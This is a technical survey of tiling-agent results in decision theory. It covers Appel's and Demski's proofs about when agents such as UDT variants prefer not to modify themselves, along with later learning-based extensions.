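Appel listed nine obstacles to a general tiling result when writing up Sam's theorem and, by Appel's assessment, the new construction overcomes three of them. Sam's theorem puts actions directly into the utility function, which brings in the weaknesses of CDT. The new agent avoids these weaknesses by conditioning on the action it takes.

Conditioning normally works badly for long plans. A specific series of 20 two-way choices may have a probability of about one in a million, so any estimate conditioned on it is unstable. The new agent instead conditions on a single action and copies a long plan one move at a time.

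The agent also has a reliable way to refer to itself. An agent that identifies its future actions with the output of its present code will calculate the wrong thing once it rewrites that code. Appel defines the nth action as whatever the nth program in the chain outputs, and this definition remains correct after any rewrite.

Two obstacles remain in a milder form. The first is computing what a rival program would do. Sam's proof has to turn the program into a list of actions in advance, which is hopeless if the program reacts to its surroundings or to the agent's probabilities. Appel's proof only requires tomorrow's agent to compute the rival's next move. This still makes the argmax policy much more powerful than the policies it compares itself with, and Appel was not fully satisfied with that. The second obstacle is that an agent gets no feedback on rewrites it never tries. Appel reduces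 this problem by assuming that the environment responds only to actions, and by conditioning on an action, which is more probable than any particular choice of policy.

Two more problems are avoided rather than solved. The fairness assumption excludes environments that punish whatever the agent's original code would have done. The proof also doesn't cover an agent that must spell out its own future actions. It refers only to "whatever the argmax policy picks", without naming the action.

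Forgetting is still a problem. Suppose an agent considers following another program for a while, and its far-future self will no longer remember when that period began. The future self will assume it behaved as usual in the part it has forgotten, so it will evaluate the wrong history. Today's agent therefore cannot rely on the future self's estimates, and conditional future-trust probably fails. Appel found it suggestive that the new proof describes the past abstractly, without listing each action, but did not develop this into a solution.

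The proof does not address the last obstacle, long chains of trust. Sam's theorem covers a fixed number of steps because each further step requires more approximate equalities to hold at the same time. If the agent adds one equality a day, and the tth takes 2ᵗ days to become accurate, then on day 10 it depends on one that needs 1,024 days. Appel compared this to someone who is sure that a steady swimmer would reach a distant island, but stays on the beach for fear of giving up partway. Because the 2018 proof involves looking only one step ahead, Appel hoped that small errors would not compound, but the proof uses exact equalities, so it does not test this.

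### Demski's reading

Demski called Appel's result "very preliminary" in October 2018 but thought it got closer to the real question than Sam's theorem, which shows only that an agent does not envy another's actions. In counterfactual mugging, for example, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails it asks the agent for money, and on heads it pays out a much larger sum, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that sees tails has nothing to gain by paying, yet before the toss it would want to become an agent that pays. This problem satisfies every assumption of Sam's theorem and still gives the agent a reason to modify itself. Appel's theorem at least makes the choice of successor part of the decision.

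Demski was most interested in the fact that both theorems need abstract and concrete expected utility to agree. A CDT agent satisfies this if its causal expectations match its evidential ones, and Demski took that as a sign that a stable CDT agent should make them match. The argument shows that matching is sufficient but not that it is necessary, because mismatches might cancel out. For example, an agent might be equally likely to take either of two actions, with a causal estimate of 0.6 for each and evidential estimates of 0.4 and 0.8. Both sets of estimates average 0.6, so abstract and concrete expected utility agree. Demski had no strong argument against this possibility but found it odd.

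Demski and Sam also drew different lessons from matching pennies against a perfect predictor. Sam tends to call the environment unfair, since no choice of action can do well in it. Demski blames the agent's counterfactuals, its beliefs about what would have happened otherwise. A CDT agent that expects 1/2 and receives 0 every time makes an error anyone could correct, so a designer should build an agent whose counterfactuals contain no such errors. A commenter on Appel's post made a related point about ordinary reinforcement learning. An agent that learns to treat the predictor's reply as an effect of its own action has no trouble with the game, provided that its initial beliefs contain no traps that stop it from learning.

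A later edit to Demski's October 2018 post reports a betting version of his argument, in which someone can Dutch-book the CDT agent by offering it bets that it accepts but that together guarantee a loss. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) extends this to any agent whose counterfactual and conditional expectations differ, and concludes that EDT has the right counterfactuals. The Troll Bridge problem remained a worry. In it, a troll destroys a bridge only if the agent crosses because of inconsistent reasoning, but an EDT agent uses Löb's theorem to convince itself that crossing is always fatal.

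Demski stressed that the 2018 argument applies only to actions that the agent keeps taking. Nobody can win a bet about the results of an action that never happens, so nothing forces the agent to correct its beliefs about those results. Two agents can both predict the results of their own choices correctly and still choose differently. In XOR blackmail, for example, a trustworthy predictor sends the agent a letter saying that either the agent's house has a costly defect or the agent will pay the predictor on reading the letter, but not both. EDT pays because paying is evidence that the house is sound, while CDT refuses because paying cannot repair the house. Demski's intuition was that this case calls for UDT.

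Demski doubted that strange beliefs about untaken actions would be a big obstacle to tiling, because the condition shared by the two theorems concerns the action the agent takes. But Appel's fairness assumption covers the action of every rival policy, and the proof uses it for actions that the argmax agent may never choose. The agent needs reliable conditional expectations for these actions, and it can get them only by exploring.

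## Later tiling theorems for updateless agents

Demski later took the problem up again, this time for updateless agents. *Seeking Collaborators*, which LessWrong's *tiling agents* page lists under his username for 1 November 2024, invites applicants to a project on tiling. He knew of nobody else from the earlier work who was still pursuing it. A reader asked in the comments how much the Löbian obstacle still mattered. In a reply that is evidently his, since it defends his own research plan, Demski wrote that he had "lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling". Probabilistic results seemed strong enough to him, and the solutions they relied on looked less suspicious. He also preferred proving safety properties of a whole system to proving each of its actions safe.

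The reader wondered whether self-trust was needed at all, since designers could keep the learning algorithm fixed and let only what it learns become powerful, which might make good behaviour easier to guarantee. Demski replied that if nobody knows what algorithm training produces, nobody can rule out inner agents with their own views on self-improvement.

Demski also explained why an earlier probabilistic approach had not solved the problem. MIRI researchers had used reflective oracles to let probabilistic agents represent themselves. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that lets a computation look ahead to the output of any computation, including itself. An agent with such an oracle can foresee everything its successor will do, so it can easily trust the successor. But no real machine could have one, and the result would not satisfy the Vingean principle.

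### Choosing a whole policy at once

Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport published their first theorems in *Understanding Trust* (March 2025). They drop Appel's chain of programs and represent an agent's policy as a table that lists one action for each possible observation, where observations include the agent's memories. Some actions are self-modifying, meaning they overwrite other entries in the table. Each self-modifying action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the table unchanged. For example, a robot could rewire its circuits with a soldering iron or only pretend to. The agent at one moment trusts itself at another moment if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that other version of itself.

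The theorems cover two versions of updateless decision theory, both due to Wei Dai, who proposed the first in 2009 and corrected it in 2010:

- UDT 1.0: on observing o, take the action a that maximises E( u | my response to o is a ).
- UDT 1.1: adopt the policy π that maximises E( u | my policy is π ).

Here u is the utility, and both expectations use the agent's prior, the beliefs it held before it observed anything. In counterfactual mugging with a fair coin, a demand for $10 and a prize of $100, the policy of paying has an expected value of $45 under the prior. The agent therefore pays even after seeing the coin land on the side where it is asked for the $10.

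The theorem for UDT 1.1 assumes only policy fairness, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on how the agent behaves once all its self-modifications have taken effect. A fair world may punish an agent for walking east, since the agent can walk somewhere else, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python.

Theorem 1: under policy fairness, UDT 1.1 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy.

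To prove this, we can start with any policy that includes self-modifications, write the changes they would make directly into the table, and replace each self-modifying action with its twin. The new policy produces the same behaviour, so by fairness it has the same expected utility, and the original is no better.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport found this result unsatisfying. A single calculation settles every response in advance, so the agent has no later decision to trust. It is also not feasible to build a powerful agent that chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. A realistic agent has to do some of its reasoning when it meets a new situation.

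### The two buttons

UDT 1.0 does some of that thinking separately for each observation, while it is still uncertain about its other responses. The agent therefore has another decision to trust, but it can also fail to coordinate with itself.

Suppose someone asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is now the second round and asks again. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5 and a mixture pays nothing. The agent knows these terms in both rounds. Let q be the probability it gives to its other choice being red, whichever button it presses now. It then expects 5q dollars from red and 10(1 − q) dollars from green, so it presses red if q is above 2/3. (If the two rounds looked identical, one entry in the table would govern both, and the agent would press green.)

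At q = 0.8, pressing red is worth $4 and pressing green is worth $2. If the agent can also press green in the first round and modify itself to press green in the second, that option is worth $10, so the agent prefers to modify itself. Any tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 therefore has to exclude such coordination problems.

Theorem 2 does this with an assumption called policy coordination. Under this assumption, if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then each of its responses, judged separately, is at least as good as the actual response. The button example violates this, because pressing green twice is better than pressing red twice, but a single green press looks worse than a single red one. With policy coordination and policy fairness, the proof takes a few lines. But the paper containing the theorem calls the assumption "bold and unjustifiable", since the agent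 ends up trusting its decisions because of a premise that they are good, with its decision procedure playing little part.

### Theorem 3

Their main result replaces that premise with reasoning the agent does about its own decision rule. It has five assumptions:

- Limited self-modification: each self-modifying action changes the response to exactly one other observation, and the new response is an ordinary action.
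- Fine-grained fairness: a self-modifying action is worth the same as its ordinary twin, given that the agent would have made the imposed response anyway.
- Faith in joint argmax: consider the best pair of responses to two observations. The agent expects at least as much when it describes the second response only as "whichever one belongs to the best pair" as when it names it.
- Action coordination: the agent is certain that the best response to an observation, judged separately, is also the one that belongs to the best pair.
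- Knowledge of the decision procedure: the agent is certain that each of its responses is whatever the UDT 1.0 rule selects, though it may not know which action that is.

Theorem 3: under these assumptions, UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action.

Let m be a self-modifying action, available at observation o, that imposes the response b to another observation o′, and let m̂ be the twin of m. The notation "o: a" means "my response to o is a". In the chain below, a ranges over ordinary actions and a′ over all possible responses to o′.

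1. E( u | o: m ) = E( u | o: m̂, o′: b ), by fine-grained fairness.
2. This is at most max over a of E( u | o: a, o′: b ), because m̂ is one of the ordinary actions.
3. That is at most max over a and a′ of E( u | o: a, o′: a′ ), because b is one of the possible responses to o′.
4. By faith in joint argmax, that is at most max over a of E( u | o: a, o′: the response in the best pair ).
5. By action coordination, this equals max over a of E( u | o: a, o′: the best response judged separately ).
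6. The agent already knows that it will respond to o′ in this way, so supposing it adds nothing. What remains is max over a of E( u | o: a ).

The self-modification is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary action. The agent reaches this conclusion without working out what it will do at o′, as the Vingean principle requires.

Theorem 4, an earlier version in an appendix, has a stricter coordination assumption. Learning any one ordinary response the agent gives in another situation must never change which response is best in the current one. The button problem always violates this assumption, because an agent that learns its other choice is red should press red too. The problem can still meet Theorem 3's requirement, which is only that the separately best response and the jointly best one be the same, since both can be green.

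### How much the agent has to know

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport consider faith in joint argmax a strong assumption. It requires the agent to either know or overestimate how good its response will be, though the agent does not need to know which response it will choose. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle".

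The button example shows that the assumption must rule out all doubt, because any doubt about the other choice gives the agent an incentive to modify itself. Suppose the agent knows that its other choice will follow the UDT 1.0 rule, but hasn't finished working out what the rule recommends and is only 90 per cent sure that the answer is green. Pressing green then has an expected value of $9. Rewiring itself to press green both times is worth $10, so the agent modifies itself, even though it was probably going to press green anyway.

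The assumptions also place expectations inside other expectations, so the agent's probabilities have to describe themselves. A framework by Paul Christiano and colleagues allows this without contradiction, but it isn't computationally feasible either. Self-modification is also severely limited, since a modification always works as intended, changes only one response and cannot trigger another modification. The authors expect that future theorems can relax these limits a good deal, though perhaps not entirely for agents that learn. A learning agent can never finish observing the consequences of a permanent change, so it cannot learn from experience whether the change was good.

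Several of the five assumptions have counterparts in Appel's proof, although *Understanding Trust* does not draw the comparison. Both proofs need a fairness assumption. Faith in joint argmax serves much the same purpose as Appel's assumption that abstract and concrete expected utility agree, since each allows the proof to replace a named action with "whatever the rule picks". It is somewhat weaker in form, requiring an inequality where Appel required an equality. Knowledge of the decision procedure makes explicit Appel's implicit assumption that the agent can reason about the rule its successor will follow.

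These theorems have no counterpart to conditional future-trust, the most disputed of Appel's assumptions. An updateless agent judges all its decisions by the same prior, so it has no later estimate to trust. The theorems must instead assume that this prior is good enough to guide every decision the agent will ever make.

The reference list of *Understanding Trust* does not include Appel's post. A footnote credits the approach to work that Linda Linsefors and Alex Mennen did during an internship at MIRI.

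### An agent with a bad prior

That drawback is serious for a logical inductor. Its earliest beliefs can be almost anything, because it has not yet had time to calculate, and an updateless agent would keep acting on them. Demski and Martín Soto earlier tried to build UDT on logical induction. Demski and his co-authors describe the resulting version as not very good, and it gave no tiling theorem.

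They use a variant of counterfactual mugging to explain what a better version should do. A predictor has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand, and shows the agent some practice tosses before the real one. If the real toss lands heads, the predictor asks for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor may pay $100, depending on what the agent would have done on heads. In version A, the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing these particular practice tosses. If h is the probability of heads given those tosses, paying is worthwhile when 100(1 − h) > 10h, or h < 10/11.

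In version B, the chance of getting the $100 equals the total probability that the agent pays, over all the practice tosses it might have seen. If a sequence of practice tosses has probability r, a policy of paying after it adds 100 × 1/2 × r = 50r dollars to the expected winnings and costs at most 10r dollars, so the agent should pay no matter what the tosses showed.

UDT thus uses the evidence exactly when the predictor does. The paper's goal is an agent that treats the results of its own calculations in the same way, acting as if it had learned from them unless it has a good reason not to. The paper leaves open how to achieve this, partly because it is unclear what counts as an observation when an agent learns something just by thinking for longer.

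Their candidate for such an observation is the complete list of the agent's beliefs. For a logical inductor, a sentence that describes tomorrow's full price list is far longer than any sentence it prices today. Sam Eisenstat's unpublished Bayesian logical induction, which the paper's second appendix describes, assigns probabilities to these long sentences under constraints such as this one:

Pₙ( φ | the price list on day m is Q ) = Q(φ), for every later day m.

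Conditional on a particular future price list, the agent's current probability for φ equals the price of φ on that list. For example, an agent that now gives φ a probability of 0.5 may think tomorrow's price is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7.

The constraint would also be relevant to Appel's dispute, though the paper does not mention this. Suppose tomorrow's price for "today's action is x" is certain to be exactly 0 or 1. Conditioning on the action being x then only rules out the possible price lists that give this sentence a price of 0. On each remaining list, today's estimate of the utility equals tomorrow's, which is conditional future-trust in the narrow case the 2018 proof uses. But the constraints also allow an agent that is certain its prices will never change, and such an agent would be wrong almost every day. The paper treats the proposal as incomplete for this reason.

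### Learning instead of omniscience

*Tiling Without Omniscience* is an attempt to extend Theorem 3 to an agent that learns the values of its actions over many rounds. The working paper is undated but cites a manuscript from September 2025. It appears on the website of Ed, a doctoral student in mathematics who gives no surname there.

Ed's first result bounds the error when the proof's assumptions hold only approximately. If faith in joint argmax fails by at most ε, the final comparison is also off by at most ε, because the proof uses this assumption only once and no other step magnifies the error. Action coordination and knowledge of the decision procedure can also fail slightly, and each failure adds its own error. If the three errors are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent overvalues self-modification by at most 0.04. A fourth error arises because a self-modifying action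 and its ordinary equivalent may have different estimates even when their true values are the same.

To show that these errors shrink, Ed turns to bounded rational inductive agents, a model that Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2023. Each hypothesis in this model consists of a recommended action and a promised reward, and the agent tests whether following the recommendation yields that reward. Here the recommended action is a pair of responses, one for each of two observations. If the agent's estimates track the rewards it receives, its average shortfall from the best pair approaches zero.

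A guarantee that the average error goes to zero is weaker than the one in Theorem 3. An agent that errs by the maximum amount on rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on makes 100 errors in its first 10,000 rounds. Its average error is then 0.01 and still falling, but the errors never stop. If the best pair beats every inferior pair by some fixed margin, the proportion of rounds with a wrong choice also goes to zero. Even so, one bad round may be enough for an agent to change itself permanently.

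The first version of the theorem also assumes that one response to o is best whatever the agent does at o′, and that choosing it is not evidence about what the agent does at o′. Without the second assumption, the better response can look worse. Suppose response A yields 0.9 or 0.2, depending on what the agent does at o′, and response B yields 0.8 or 0.1 in the same two cases. A is better in both cases. But if choosing A is conclusive evidence of the second case and choosing B is conclusive evidence of the first, the agent expects 0.2 from A and 0.8 from B.

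Another condition, action-coordination honesty, requires the truly best response to be an ordinary action. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, since the agent then only has to learn the true values to see that self-modification is no improvement. A second version of the theorem keeps this condition but weakens those on how responses interact, and it guarantees tiling only within a set of policies that may not include the best policy.

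The third version needs none of these conditions, but it requires exploration. The agent must face the same decision repeatedly and try every pair of responses infinitely often, on a fraction of rounds that shrinks to zero. The average reward of each pair must also stay constant. The agent never has to test an irreversible modification, because fairness makes each modification equal in value to a pair of ordinary responses that it can test safely. The agent then learns which pair is best, and its average preference for self-modification goes to zero.

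This partly resolves the tension Appel noticed between exploration and tiling. In Ed's theorem, the loss from exploring vanishes on average, and so does the incentive to build a successor that never explores. But in any round where it explores, the agent still does worse than it could.

Ed's agent also keeps a single set of beliefs throughout. If the successor had its own logical inductor, the proof would need a way for one agent to evaluate the other's prices. Ed suggests a mechanism from *Communication & Trust*, a 2025 paper by Demski. In *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (January 2026), Demski calls that paper an incremental improvement on *Understanding Trust*. In *Communication & Trust*, the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its own computation, rather than treating self-modifying actions separately and assuming that they always work.

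Demski has since proposed studying trust between separate inductors directly. MATS's *Abram Demski* page, written for applicants to its research mentoring programme, describes a model with one inductor representing human scientific and philosophical progress and another representing AI progress, and asks when the first should trust the second. This model drops updatelessness, so trust in another reasoner's later estimates becomes the central problem again.

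*The Self-Improvement Problem* (October 2026) uses the theory of computation to study agents that modify themselves only after verifying that the proposed change is an improvement. Kleene's recursion theorem allows programs whose behaviour depends on their own descriptions, and the paper uses such programs to show that verification has a gap that no better measure of improvement can close. Closing it requires limits on computation, such as a bounded evaluation and a finite set of proposals. Appel's agent, with its finite list of policies, already works under similar limits.
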